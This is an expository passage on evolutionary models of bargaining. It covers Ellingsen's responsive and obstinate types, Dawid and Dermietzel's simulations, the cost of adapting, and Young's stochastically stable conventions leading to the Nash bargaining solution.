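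Dawid and Dermietzel follow one such run in detail. Every 50 periods, all agents reconsidered their strategies at the same time, and each was more likely to copy agents with higher average payoffs. For most of the first 20,000 periods, nearly all agents were fair. Then mutation made a few agents responsive. They gained a small advantage from a short-lived group who demanded 0.2, and then spread further by drift. Deals were still equal splits until about period 23,000, when mutation produced a few agents who demanded the entire surplus. These agents spread quickly and eliminated both the responsive and the fair types, after which virtually every bargain failed.

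With 100 agents, a 1 per cent mutation rate and twelve strategies, one of them switches to demanding everything about once every twelve rounds of updating, or once every 600 periods. Many such agents must have come and gone while fair types were still common, so a lack of greedy mutants did not delay the breakdown.

The population was then unstable for almost 10,000 periods. When nobody is earning anything, two mutants with compatible demands can transform the population, because if they meet, they are the only agents with a payoff for others to copy. They have roughly a 40 per cent chance of meeting within 50 periods. Mutants who demand 0.7 and 0.3 would turn the population into a mixture of those two demands, and two who demand 0.5 would make almost everyone fair in a single update. Mixtures of greedy and modest demands did appear in the run, but responsive newcomers do well in them, and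 these newcomers brought back the conditions for another breakdown. This cycle repeated until a fair population happened to emerge, and the equal split then lasted to the end.

If the run had stopped after 20,000 periods, it would have looked like good evidence that the equal split is secure. Research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma has had the same problem. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* cites early simulations, most of them 200 generations long, in which cooperation emerged but the runs ended too soon to show whether it would collapse.

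### Why stronger selection usually helped

For their main results, Dawid and Dermietzel used a simpler rule of imitation. An agent who reconsiders looks at 5, 30 or all 100 members of the population and copies the one with the highest average payoff. The more agents it can see, the stronger the selection. Either everyone reconsiders at the same time or each agent does so independently, and the average interval is 5 or 50 periods. They ran each of the twelve combinations 20 times and measured how far demands were from half, averaged over all agents and periods:

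| When agents reconsider | Best of 5 | Best of 30 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together, every 50 periods | 0.219 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| All together, every 5 periods | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| Independently, every 50 periods on average | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| Independently, every 5 periods on average | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.041 |

If everyone always demanded the whole surplus, the deviation would be 0.5. The worst result, 0.219, is therefore what we would see if everyone demanded the whole surplus 44 per cent of the time and half of it otherwise. The best result, 0.033, corresponds to demanding the whole surplus about 7 per cent of the time.

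Both extremes come from the top row, where everyone reconsidered together every 50 periods. Agents there earned 0.297 on average when they copied the best of 5 (weak selection) and 0.46 when they copied the best of 100 (strong selection). Any agreement gives the two parties an average of 0.5 under this payoff rule, so about 41 per cent of bargains failed under weak selection and 8 per cent under strong selection.

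The equal split still broke down under strong selection, where everyone copies the single most successful agent. In the run that Dawid and Dermietzel show, it broke down more often than in the run with payoff-weighted copying, but each breakdown was much shorter. Under strong selection, a tiny difference in payoff can make the whole population uniform at the next update, so a few responsive agents are unlikely to remain among fair ones and slowly drift towards a majority.

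Responsive agents can also take over more quickly if one agent mutates to become responsive at the same time as another becomes modest. If the two meet before the next update, the responsive agent takes more from the modest one than a fair agent would. If this gives the responsive agent the highest average payoff in the population, every agent copies it, and none is left to refuse the next greedy mutant's demand.

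The same speed then shortens the breakdown. The population jumps from one uniform demand to another, and because every uniform demand except half is highly unstable, it soon reaches half and stays there. Dawid and Dermietzel add that fast convergence does little harm in this coordination problem, because the population has to settle on one of eleven demands and mutation introduces each of them often enough. They concede that this might change if there were many more possible demands.

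The one exception to the pattern is in the third row, where the deviation rose from 0.156 to 0.169 when agents saw 30 others instead of 5. Chance could easily produce a difference that small over 20 runs, and the deviation fell to 0.083 when agents could see everybody.

More frequent updating lets a population abandon hopeless demands sooner. This seems to matter most under weak selection, where the deviation fell from 0.219 to 0.089 when everyone reconsidered every 5 periods instead of every 50. But an average over 5 bargains depends heavily on luck, so if everyone simultaneously copies the best of 100, the whole population may follow an agent who was merely lucky in its opponents. Under this copying rule, more frequent updating raised the deviation from 0.033 to 0.050. When agents reconsidered independently, a lucky streak could mislead only those updating at the time, and frequent updating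 helped.

Dawid and Dermietzel interpret the number of agents each agent can see as a measure of how closely connected a society is. On this reading, knowing how much others have earned usually helps the equal split. The breakdowns come instead from knowing an opponent's demand before bargaining, and responsive types could not exist without that knowledge.

### Do the simulations contradict the theorem?

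Ellingsen's theorem implies that a population with a fair majority will stay close to its original state after one small disturbance, but not that it will return to that state. If a disturbance raises the responsive share from 36 to 38 per cent, the population is still neutrally stable and will stay close to its new position, but the next disturbance can move it further. In the simulations, mistakes never stop and the population is small enough to drift, so it can cross the threshold without contradicting the theorem.

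These breakdowns do make the theorem less reliable as a forecast. Dawid and Dermietzel set out to show that results about local stability can mislead, and two failed bargains in every five is far from a unique equal split. It is harder to say how much this matters in general, because the best setting stayed close to half most of the time. They say that reasonable changes to the population size, the mutation rate or the number of possible demands didn't alter the qualitative findings. But drift is much slower in large populations, so breakdowns are probably more frequent with 100 agents than they would be with 100,000.

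An equilibrium can be neutrally stable with or without this weakness. In *But Some Neutrally Stable Strategies are More Neutrally Stable than Others*, van Veelen (2010) proposed a stricter test, robustness against indirect invasions. A strategy fails if some newcomers who do no better than the incumbents can make it possible for others to do better. If a strategy passes, the population returns after a small disturbance to a set containing that strategy and the newcomers that can persist alongside it. Fair bargaining fails because responsive types do no better than fair ones but make greed profitable once there are enough of them.

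The standard example of an indirect invasion comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move, can keep out players who always defect. But unconditional cooperators earn the same as tit-for-tat players when everyone is cooperating, so they can drift in, and defectors can then exploit them. Dawid and Dermietzel note that their own cycles resemble such cycles.

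A failed invasion by greedy players makes the next one easier in the demand game, because players who yield to greedy demands do better than those who resist them. Fair bargainers are worse off in this respect than tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat loses to a defector only in the first round, whereas an unconditional cooperator loses in every round, so a failed invasion by defectors removes some of the unconditional cooperators who made the population vulnerable.

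The breakdowns also depend on which strategies the modeller allows. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) warn that adding neutral strategies can change the outcome even when selection is strong, and they recommend including every strategy of comparable complexity instead of a hand-picked few. Dawid and Dermietzel's comparison with and without responsive types illustrates the warning, but the only agents in their model who can recognise an opponent give way to every demand. They could have included an agent who takes the remainder from modest opponents and insists on half from everyone else. This agent would do at least as well as a fair type against any opponent and better against most modest ones, and greedy types would get nothing from it. The arrival of modest agents would then no longer give an advantage to those who yield to greedy demands, though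 the arrival of greedy agents still would, and drift would remain possible.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma and similar games may have no such repair. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that when the game is likely enough to continue, some neutral newcomer can always drift into an equilibrium population and give a second newcomer an advantage. The drift from fair to responsive bargaining, however, requires the two types to earn exactly the same when every deal is an equal split, and that tie would end if adapting lowered a bargainer's payoff even slightly.

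## What an uncertain surplus and a cost of adapting change

Responsive bargainers can drift into a fair population because adapting to an opponent neither helps nor hurts them there. This tie depends on two of Ellingsen's assumptions, that everyone knows the size of the surplus and that adapting has no cost. A bargainer who can adapt may earn more than one who can't if the size varies, but earns less if adapting has a cost and there is nothing to adapt to.

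### When the surplus varies in size

Suppose two people each insist on £50. If there is £100 to divide, they reach a deal. If there is £90, they get nothing, and if there is £110, they leave £10 unclaimed. Someone who can adjust their demand avoids both mistakes. Ellingsen weighed this value of flexibility against the value of commitment in the 1995 working paper.

These mistakes arise only if obstinate bargainers demand a fixed amount. If each demanded 50 per cent of the surplus instead, their demands would be compatible whatever its size.

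Ellingsen found that with enough variation in the size of the surplus, responsive types persist in equilibrium alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some bargains fail. According to the working paper, they fail because flexibility attracts greed. Khan reports a further result from Ellingsen's article, that with some perturbation in the size of the surplus, a stable population contains only fair types. The two results are consistent if Khan is describing slight variation. In that case, a stable population can be almost half responsive when the size is certain, has no responsive types when it varies a little, and has them again, alongside greedy ones, when it varies a lot.

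Nash's blurred demand game, in which slightly excessive claims still have some chance of succeeding, suggests one reason why slight variation might have this effect. Suppose nobody learns the exact size of the surplus before making a claim. Fair types then settle on the demand at which the gain from asking for slightly more balances the added risk of losing the deal. A newcomer who asks for a little more than this loses almost nothing against fair types and gains against responsive types, who lower their own claims to make room. Halving the excess roughly halves the gain but cuts the loss to about a quarter, so some small excess is profitable however few responsive types there are.

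Suppose the surplus lies between 0.9 and 1.1, with sizes near 0.9 rare and larger ones steadily more likely. The balancing demand is then about 0.470. A newcomer who demands 0.48 does better than the fair types once 13 per cent of the population is responsive. If the newcomer demands 0.472 instead, the responsive share need only be 2.5 per cent.

This illustration is not Ellingsen's proof, but if the reasoning is right, slight uncertainty makes fair bargaining less secure. When the size of the surplus was certain, asking for an extra 0.01 lost the whole deal with every fair opponent, so a fair majority was enough to keep out greedier demands. With uncertainty, this requires a population with no responsive types, but responsive types still earn as much as fair types, so nothing stops them from drifting in. The argument also requires the surplus to vary smoothly. If it had only a few possible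 sizes, a small excess could again lose a large share of deals.

Responsive types can benefit from variation in the surplus if they learn its size before making a claim and obstinate types don't. If the surplus is 0.9 half the time and 1.1 the other half, fair types who want to be sure of a deal demand 0.45. A responsive type takes whatever is left, either 0.45 or 0.65, and averages 0.55. As responsive types spread, greedy types can exploit them in the usual way. When adapting is free, responsive types have this advantage however little the surplus varies, so it can explain why slight and heavy variation would have different effects only once adapting has a cost.

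### What a cost does to a fair population

Suppose a responsive type incurs a cost c in every encounter, perhaps because it spends time finding out whom it is facing. The illustrative calculations below subtract this cost from its payoffs in Ellingsen's model, with the surplus again fixed at 1.

In an entirely fair population, the incumbents earn 0.5 and a responsive newcomer earns 0.5 − c. Newcomers with any other fixed demand already did worse than the incumbents. The population is therefore evolutionarily stable for any c above zero.

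Occasional disagreement between responsive types has the same effect in principle, but a much weaker one when they are rare, because they seldom meet. If responsive types make up 1 per cent of the population and fail to agree with each other one time in ten, they earn only 0.0005 less than fair types. An adapting cost of 0.01 puts them 0.01 behind however many of them there are.

Binmore, Piccione and Samuelson, in *Evolutionary Stability in Alternating-Offers Bargaining Games*, use a similar tie-breaker in a game where two players take turns proposing a division. They modify neutral stability so that a simple strategy beats a more complex one when both earn the same. Players then agree immediately in any equilibrium that meets the modified condition. In the demand game, this tie-breaker would favour the fair type, which needs no information about its opponent, over the responsive type. But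 it applies only when payoffs are equal, and a very small cost of adapting matters only when they are nearly equal, since any noticeable gain from adapting outweighs it.

Mistakes and experiments produce such gains. If a share m of the population demands 0.2, a responsive type gets 0.8 from each of these opponents, while a fair type gets 0.5. Responsive types are therefore ahead by 0.3m before the cost c is deducted, and they decline relative to fair types only if c is larger than 0.3m. A cost of 0.01 is enough to make them decline when 3 per cent of the population demands 0.2, but not when 4 per cent does.

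Responsive types gain less when mistakes are spread over all possible demands. If newcomers are divided equally among the twelve strategies in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, responsive types earn about 0.21m more than fair types under Ellingsen's payoffs, where m is the newcomers' share of the population. Under the simulations' own rule, which divides the whole surplus whenever claims are compatible, they earn about 0.11m more. If m is 1 per cent, a cost of adapting of roughly 0.002 offsets the advantage in the first case and 0.001 in the second. These are averages, and a temporary surge of modest or greedy types could still help responsive types spread.

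A cost of adapting also lets fair types recover after a failed greedy invasion, which they could otherwise do only by chance. The earlier population started with 60 per cent fair types, 30 per cent responsive types and 10 per cent greedy types who demand 0.8. With a cost of 0.01, the 0.2 that responsive types get from each greedy opponent gives them a higher payoff than fair types only while more than 5 per cent of the population is greedy. By the time the greedy share has fallen to about 2 per cent, the ratio of responsive to fair types has returned to its starting level. It then keeps falling, so the next greedy group meets fewer people who will give way.

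Chance can still outweigh a cost of this size in a small population. Suppose half the population is responsive, the rest is fair, and people copy others in proportion to their payoffs. A cost of 0.01 then reduces the responsive share by about half a percentage point per round of copying. Chance typically moves the share by about the same amount per round in a population of 10,000, and by about ten times as much in a population of 100. The effect of the cost accumulates over time while chance movements partly cancel out, but in the smaller population the cost would need roughly a hundred rounds to have as large an effect as chance.

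### The unequal mixtures a cost protects

When adapting is free, responsive newcomers can break up any stable mixture of greedy types who demand d and modest types who demand 1 − d, but a cost of adapting can prevent this.

Before the cost, the newcomer's advantage over everyone else in the mixture is, as before,

(2d − 1)(1 − d)/d.

At d = 0.6 this is 0.133. It peaks at about 0.172 when d is about 0.71. It shrinks towards zero as d approaches a half, because the two demands become so similar that choosing between them hardly matters. It also shrinks towards zero as d approaches 1, because there are very few modest opponents to exploit, even though choosing correctly matters a great deal.

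If the cost exceeds the advantage, responsive newcomers earn less than the incumbents and the mixture survives. Small costs therefore protect two very different sets of mixtures:

| Cost of adapting | Largest share demanding 0.2 that the cost offsets in a fair population | Protected mixtures, by greedy demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | Below 0.505 or above 0.990 |
| 0.05 | 17% | Below 0.528 or above 0.947 |
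| 0.10 | 33% | Below 0.565 or above 0.885 |
| 0.15 | 50% | Below 0.625 or above 0.800 |

A cost of adapting above 0.172 protects every unequal mixture. The outcome then depends on the population's starting point, as in Skyrms's model, which had no responsive types.

Mixtures near an equal split waste little of the surplus. With demands of 0.52 and 0.48, everyone earns 0.48 on average. With demands of 0.95 and 0.05, everyone earns only 0.05 on average, yet a cost of adapting of 0.05 is enough to keep responsive newcomers out.

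Fair newcomers can still break up these extreme mixtures if enough arrive together. If the greedy and modest types stay in their original proportions to each other, fair newcomers earn more than either type once they exceed a share 1 − d of the population, where d is the greedy demand. This threshold is 5 per cent when the greedy demand is 0.95 and 48 per cent when it is 0.52. Fair types can therefore replace the most wasteful mixtures most easily, while milder ones can last a long time.

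A cost of adapting does more harm where greedy types already exploit responsive ones. If greedy types demand g and the cost is c, their share of the population settles at 2g − 1 + 2c. The cost lowers the payoff to responsive types, so fewer of them remain. With a demand of 0.8, a cost of 0.05 raises the greedy share from 60 to 70 per cent. The share of bargains that fail rises from 36 per cent to nearly half, and the average payoff falls from 0.32 to 0.24.

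However, once escalation has led almost everyone to demand the whole surplus, the cost of adapting helps fair types. Responsive newcomers incur this cost, c, even when they earn nothing, so fair types are more likely to outnumber them, which is the condition for a return to the equal split.

### When variation outweighs the cost

A cost of adapting and a varying surplus can together produce both outcomes attributed to Ellingsen's model. In this example, unlike in that model, adapting costs 0.02. The surplus is equally likely to be small or large, and averages 1. Obstinate types fix their demand without knowing the size of the surplus, while responsive types learn both the size and the opponent's demand. Two responsive types split the surplus equally.

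If the surplus is either 0.99 or 1.01, fair types can demand 0.495 and always reach a deal with each other. A responsive newcomer averages 0.505 against them, but keeps only 0.485 after the 0.02 cost of adapting. Newcomers with other fixed demands also earn less than 0.495, so the fair population is evolutionarily stable. Responsive types' average gain from adjusting equals the size of the variation, so they can invade only if the surplus varies by more than 2 per cent either way.

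When the surplus is either 0.6 or 1.4, a fixed demand for half the smaller surplus is 0.3. Responsive newcomers to a population that makes this demand earn 0.68 after the cost of adapting. Once responsive types are common, greedy types can profit by demanding 0.6, the whole of the smaller surplus. A mixture of 60 per cent greedy and 40 per cent responsive types is then evolutionarily stable. Both types earn 0.42, and 18 per cent of bargains fail because two greedy types cannot agree when the surplus is small.

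Variation in the surplus also stops demands from escalating as they do when its size is known. Anyone who demands more than 0.6 gets nothing when the surplus is small. A demand of 0.8, for example, succeeds against everyone when the surplus is large, but it averages 0.4, which is less than the incumbents earn. The mixture wastes some of the surplus but does not lead to complete disagreement.

Some populations with this much variation do not end up there. If everyone demands 0.7, which is half the larger surplus, deals succeed only when the surplus is large, so the average payoff is 0.35. A responsive newcomer can do no better against these opponents, and the cost of adapting lowers its payoff to 0.33. Responsive types would have to make up more than 13 per cent of the population before their agreements with each other covered that cost.

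## When evolution selects the Nash bargaining solution

So far, everyone has belonged to a single population, so greedy types sometimes meet each other and get nothing. But house buyers bargain only with sellers. If every buyer demands 0.7 and every seller demands 0.3, greedy bargainers never meet, and every pair reaches a deal that divides the full amount.

Evolution can therefore preserve an unequal division between two separate populations. The equal split is the Nash bargaining solution only when the two sides are alike. In a different kind of model, populations end up near the Nash solution even when the sides differ, but only because people occasionally make mistakes.

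### Why Ellingsen's argument needs a single population

Suppose all buyers demand 0.7 and all sellers 0.3, and then 5 per cent of each side start demanding half. The new sellers can reach a deal only with the new buyers, so they earn 0.025 on average while other sellers earn 0.3. The new buyers always get 0.5, but other buyers average 0.665. Both groups of newcomers die out. Every exact division that gives both sides something resists small groups of newcomers for the same reason.

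In a single population, responsive newcomers broke up unequal mixtures by taking more from modest opponents than from greedy ones. Here, every seller makes the same demand, so a responsive buyer takes 0.7 from each obstinate seller, just as other buyers do. A responsive seller likewise takes 0.3 from each obstinate buyer. Responsive types earn different payoffs from the incumbents only when they meet each other and split equally. The buyer then gets 0.5 instead of 0.7, so responsive buyers die out.

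Responsive sellers can become more common, but a buyer who demands everything earns more than 0.7 only if over 70 per cent of sellers are responsive. Until their share passes that level, obstinate sellers who insist on 0.3 protect the unequal division, just as fair types protected the equal split.

Under the replicator dynamics, the division that two such populations reach depends on their starting point. In Peyton Young's 1993 model, people make occasional mistakes, which removes this dependence.

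### Bargaining from precedent

Khan and Peeters (2012) restate the model in *Cognitive hierarchies in adaptive play* before extending it. In each period, one buyer and one seller meet, and each claims a share that is a multiple of a small unit δ. Each makes the claim that would have done best on average against a random sample of the other side's recent claims.

If people sample a small enough part of the record, they eventually settle on a convention, where every entry in the record is the same division. This takes some luck. Several buyers in a row may draw similar samples and make the same claim, and the next few sellers may then sample only those claims and ask for the remainder. Once the division fills the record, every sample gives both sides a reason to repeat it.

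Any exact division can become a convention, so best replies alone don't favour the Nash solution. Young assumes that with a small probability ε, a person makes an arbitrary claim. Enough of these claims in a short time can move the population to another convention. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run fraction of time the population spends there doesn't shrink to zero as ε approaches zero.

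Suppose there are only two conventions, and it takes five errors to leave the first but three to leave the second. If one claim in a hundred is an error, the population spends very roughly 10,000 times as long in the first as in the second. If one in a thousand is an error, the ratio is about a million. As errors become rarer, the population spends almost all its time in the convention that is harder to leave.

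The assumption that people reply to past play has some experimental support. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) conditioned groups of subjects to use four different bargaining solutions, then let them play Nash's game for an extended period. In the long run, the median subject behaved as though optimising.

### How many errors it takes to upset a division

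Suppose first that both sides value money in the same straightforward way, claims come in steps of 0.1, and everyone samples 100 past claims. The convention gives buyers 0.7 and sellers 0.3.

If a buyer's sample contains 15 sellers who mistakenly asked for 0.4, claiming 0.7 would earn 0.595 on average, while claiming 0.6 would always succeed, so the buyer lowers their claim to 0.6. A seller lowers their claim only if their sample contains at least 34 buyers who mistakenly asked for 0.8, because conceding 0.1 means giving up a third of the seller's share but only a seventh of the buyer's.

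The easiest way to upset this convention therefore takes 15 errors and moves the population towards equality. Upsetting a 0.6–0.4 division takes 17, and upsetting an equal split takes 20. Errors in the other direction matter much less, because a buyer would demand 0.9 only if at least 78 of the 100 sellers had asked for just 0.1.

The general calculation compares the same two options. Let u(x) be a buyer's utility from the share x, and let a be the number of claims a buyer samples. If k of these claims are too high by δ, the buyer expects u(x)(a − k)/a from standing firm and u(x − δ) from giving way. The buyer therefore gives way when

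k ≥ a[u(x) − u(x − δ)]/u(x).

For sellers with utility v and samples of size b, the corresponding number is b[v(1 − x) − v(1 − x − δ)]/v(1 − x). When δ is small, the smaller of the two numbers, rounded up, is the number of errors needed to upset the convention.

When δ is very small, the two numbers are approximately aδu′(x)/u(x) and bδv′(1 − x)/v(1 − x), where u′ and v′ are the rates at which utility rises with a party's share. As x rises, the first falls and the second grows. The smaller number is therefore largest where they are equal:

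a u′(x)/u(x) = b v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x).

This is also the condition for maximising u(x)ᵃv(1 − x)ᵇ. The solution is the ordinary Nash bargaining solution if the samples are the same size, and otherwise gives more weight to the party with the larger samples.

In general, we find a stochastically stable state by comparing whole routes between conventions. The comparison is simple here because one convention is the hardest to leave, and the easiest way out of every other convention leads towards it.

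Sample size matters because a given number of errors makes up a smaller fraction of a larger sample. If both sides value money the same way but buyers sample 200 past claims and sellers sample 100, the stochastically stable division gives buyers about two thirds.

### An unequal Nash solution

Now suppose both sides use samples of the same size, but buyers have utility x and sellers have utility √(1 − x). The Nash product is x√(1 − x). Setting its derivative to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so x = 2/3.

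A seller with half the surplus who gives up 0.01 loses 2 per cent of the money but only about 1 per cent of the utility. Sellers therefore give way after fewer errors than buyers do. With claims in steps of 0.01 and samples of 10,000 (chosen to keep rounding from obscuring the pattern), the numbers are:

| Buyers' share | Errors by sellers that make a buyer give way | Errors by buyers that make a seller give way | Errors needed to upset the division |
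|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 | 101 | 101 |
| 0.60 | 167 | 126 | 126 |
| 0.67 | 150 | 153 | 150 |
| 0.80 | 125 | 254 | 125 |
| 0.90 | 112 | 514 | 112 |

The division that is hardest to upset gives buyers 0.67, the available claim closest to two thirds. If sellers sampled twice as many claims as buyers do, their larger samples would exactly offset the effect of their utility function, and the equal split would be the hardest to upset.

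Other differences between the parties can move the result away from Nash's formula. In *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability* (Sawa, 2021), each player has an outside option but must give it up to enter the demand game. If their claims clash, both get nothing. Players judge results against the option they gave up and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

A player with a sufficiently valuable option bargains harder and can get more than half, but a player whose option is only slightly better than the opponent's gets less than half. Suppose buyers gave up an option worth 0.1 and sellers gave up nothing. If gains count at face value and losses count 2.25 times as much, Sawa's solution gives buyers about 0.44. Without the extra weight on losses, the abandoned option wouldn't matter and the two sides would split equally.

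### How long the long run can be

Stochastic stability describes where a population spends its time when errors are extremely rare, but not how long it takes to get there. In the earlier example, with samples of 100 and a convention of 0.7 for buyers, suppose the record covers 200 encounters, 1 per cent of claims are errors, and each error is equally likely to be any of the nine possible claims. The chance that a given record contains 15 sellers who mistakenly asked for 0.4 is then less than one in a billion billion.

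A population that starts at 0.7 could stay there far longer than any real market lasts, even though the equal split is the only stochastically stable division. Smaller samples or more frequent errors would shorten the wait, but they would also weaken the prediction that the population spends nearly all its time at one convention. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2017), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, note that long waits are a well-known problem in these models and get worse as populations grow.

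### What clever bargainers change

Young's bargainers respond to past claims without considering how their opponents will respond to the same history. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Saez-Marti and Weibull, 1998) adds bargainers who do. A clever buyer samples past claims by other buyers, works out how a seller would respond to them, and makes the best reply to that response. To do this, the buyer must know the sellers' utility function.

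Clever buyers predict how sellers in general will behave but don't recognise the seller they are facing, so they aren't responsive types. Their effect depends on which side takes larger samples. Suppose both sides value money in the same way, buyers sample 1,000 claims, and sellers sample 2,000. Without clever agents, buyers get about a third. At that division, with claims in steps of 0.01, either side must make about 30 errors before the other gives way.

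A clever buyer who sees about 15 greedy errors among 1,000 past claims by buyers expects sellers to give way soon, and so asks for more. Sellers actually look at twice as many claims and would wait for about 30 errors. But the clever buyers' higher claims soon enter the record, and sellers give way once they see enough of them. The population can therefore move in the buyers' favour after half as many errors, and the stochastically stable division becomes an equal split.

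If only one side has clever members, the ordinary Nash solution replaces the one weighted by sample size when that side has the smaller samples, and the weighted solution remains otherwise. Khan and Peeters add that if both sides have clever members, the ordinary Nash solution results whatever the sample sizes. These results require some ordinary best responders on each side.

Cleverness can therefore remove the disadvantage of small samples, but it can't give a side more weight than its opponents or change which divisions can be conventions. Once a convention is established, clever and ordinary buyers make the same claim and earn the same, so ordinary buyers share any gains the clever ones have made for their side.

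Khan and Peeters also found that deeper reasoning has no further effect. Someone who reasons one step further than a clever buyer goes back to sampling sellers' claims, and the next step leads back to buyers' claims, so extra steps add no new source of errors. In *Clever agents in adaptive learning*, Matros extended the analysis to finite two-player games and found that Young's prediction also holds there, as long as some agents aren't clever. Khan and Peeters point out that this result applies when both sides' samples are the same size.

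The outcome can depend on whether sophisticated agents know the other side's utility function. Khan and Peeters consider sophisticated agents who wrongly assume that their opponents share their own utility function, and find that an equal split can then become the long-run outcome even when the parties differ. In the earlier example, where the utilities are x and √(1 − x), a sophisticated seller who thinks buyers also have square-root utility expects them to give way after half as many errors as they actually need. The seller therefore asks for more too soon, and enough such claims make buyers give way. With samples of equal size, the buyers' share in the stochastically stable division falls from two thirds to a half, so the sellers gain from their mistake.

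### When rules for answering the past compete

Young assumes that players choose best replies, whereas Khan lets rules for responding to past demands compete. In Khan's model, only populations in which everyone demands half are neutrally stable.

Khan's bargainers all belong to one population, so the result doesn't select the Nash solution between different kinds of parties, such as buyers and sellers. Newcomers in Khan's population succeed by claiming what existing demands leave over, but nothing is left over when buyers demand 0.6 and sellers demand 0.4.

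Even within one population, the result depends on a strict definition of stability. Khan describes a mixture of pessimists, who expect the highest demand in their sample, and others who expect the lowest or the most common one. In a population of 31, suppose 20 pessimists demand 0.4 and the other 11 people demand 0.6. If everyone bargains with everyone else, each earns 0.4 on average.

If one pessimist switches to a rule that demands 0.6, only 19 people still accept that demand. Everyone who demands 0.6, including the newcomer, now earns 0.38, while the remaining pessimists earn 0.4. Khan counts the mixture as unstable because the newcomer earns as much as some incumbents and the incumbents no longer all earn the same. But people who copy higher earners would switch back to demanding 0.4, which would restore the original mixture. Khan's theorem therefore excludes some mixtures that the replicator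 dynamics would preserve.

### Why the kind of error matters

Whether evolution selects the Nash solution also depends on how people revise their claims and what kinds of errors they make. *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models* (Binmore, Samuelson and Young, 2003) compares random and continuous versions of best-response learning and finds that they lead to different conditions for identifying stochastically stable outcomes. When errors are random, the demand game leads to the Nash solution, but a closely related game doesn't.

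In that related game, called a contract game, both parties get nothing unless they name exactly the same contract, so asking for too little causes failure just as asking for too much does. *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2009) uses the game to compare random errors with intentional deviations, in which people depart from a convention only towards terms they would prefer. For example, an employer who locks out workers to get a better contract is deviating intentionally.

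One example has three contracts. The last two columns show how hard it is to reach each contract from the other two, by adding up the fractions of a population that must deviate along the easiest routes. The contract with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

| Contract | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Product | Total with random errors | Total with intentional deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
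| A | 5 | 60 | 300 | 0.27 | 1.46 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 240 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| C | 36 | 1 | 36 | 0.37 | 1.69 |

Random errors lead to contract B, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it gives both sides the same fraction of their best possible payoff, in this case a third. Intentional deviations lead to contract A, which is the Nash solution because it has the largest product of payoffs.

With random errors, people can move a population towards terms that are worse for themselves, which makes no sense as a bargaining tactic. If everyone uses contract A and 12 per cent of sellers mistakenly name C, buyers do best to switch to C, where they would get 36 instead of 5. If 5 per cent of buyers then mistakenly name B, sellers gain by switching to B. With intentional deviations, the side that wants a change has to hold out until its opponents accept worse terms. For example, buyers give up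 B only once 71 per cent of sellers hold out for A.

In the demand game, Naidu and colleagues found that random errors and intentional deviations lead to the same division. This is because, in Young's derivation, the easiest way to upset a convention is to ask for slightly too much, so the errors that displace it already favour the people who make them.

In this version, people respond to the claims of the whole opposing population, which gives smaller groups an advantage. If it takes 2 per cent of a group to make the other side give way, a group of 100 needs two people and a group of 200 needs four. With 100 buyers, 200 sellers and the same simple utility function on both sides, buyers get about two thirds.

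Hwang and Rey-Bellet consider errors that are less likely the more they reduce a person's payoff. Under this rule, called logit choice, the probability of a claim is proportional to exp(βπ), where π is its expected payoff and β measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. At an equal split, asking for 0.01 too much loses 0.5, while asking for 0.01 too little loses only 0.01. People therefore err by asking for too little much more often than by asking for too much.

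However, it takes far more errors to upset a convention when players mistakenly ask for too little than when they ask for too much. If both sides value money in the same way, 2 per cent of buyers asking for 0.51 can make sellers give way, but about 98 per cent of buyers must ask for 0.49 before sellers try for 0.51. Multiplying each fraction by the payoff lost per error gives about 0.01 in both cases, so both kinds of error can matter.

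Hwang and Rey-Bellet found that the demand game still leads to the Nash solution under this rule, provided people can err in either direction. If deviations are also intentional, the outcome is more equal than the Nash solution, because some of the moves towards the Nash solution depended on people erring against their own interests. In the example with utilities x and √(1 − x), adding up the lost payoffs gives the buyers a share of about 0.65 instead of 0.67.

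That result also depends on the units of utility, a dependence Nash's conditions were meant to rule out. Doubling all the sellers' utilities would double the payoffs they lose through errors and so make those errors rarer. Buyers would then get about 0.74, although the sellers' preferences had not changed.

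## Whether opponents can see a commitment

A commitment can win a concession only from an opponent who knows about it. In Ellingsen's model, every responsive type always recognises its opponent.

At the other extreme, nobody can tell who they are facing. A responsive type must then make the same claim to everyone, so it chooses the one that does best on average across the population, much as Young's bargainers respond to a sample of past claims. Suppose most people claim half and a few demand 0.8. Claiming half is then the best response, so those who demand 0.8 get nothing, even from responsive opponents who would have claimed only 0.2 had they known. Claiming 0.2 becomes the better choice only once more than 60 per cent of opponents demand 0.8.

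If opponents can't see that a bargainer is greedy, they don't respond to that bargainer any differently, so a few greedy newcomers can't displace an equal split. Unseen greed can still last where it is already common, as in the earlier mixtures of greedy and modest types.

### Recognising some opponents

Between these extremes, suppose a responsive type recognises a greedy opponent with probability q and gives way, but otherwise claims half. A share r of the population is responsive and the rest are fair. A newcomer who demands g earns gqr on average, while everyone else earns 0.5. If q is 0.5 or less, no greedy demand can earn more than 0.5, even in a population with no fair types. Poor recognition therefore protects the equal split as effectively as a fair majority does.

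With better recognition, greedy types can live off responsive ones. If nobody is fair and the greedy demand is 0.8, the population settles as follows:

| Chance of recognising a greedy opponent | Greedy share | Bargains that fail | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 36% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 55% | 35% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 47% | 32% | 0.34 |
| 70% | 30% | 22% | 0.39 |
| 62.5% or less | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

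A player who fails to recognise a greedy opponent loses a deal, but the population does better when such failures are common, because greedy players then earn less. This holds only while 0.8 is the largest demand anyone tries. When q is above a half, newcomers who demand everything earn more than responsive types, and demands escalate as they do under perfect recognition.

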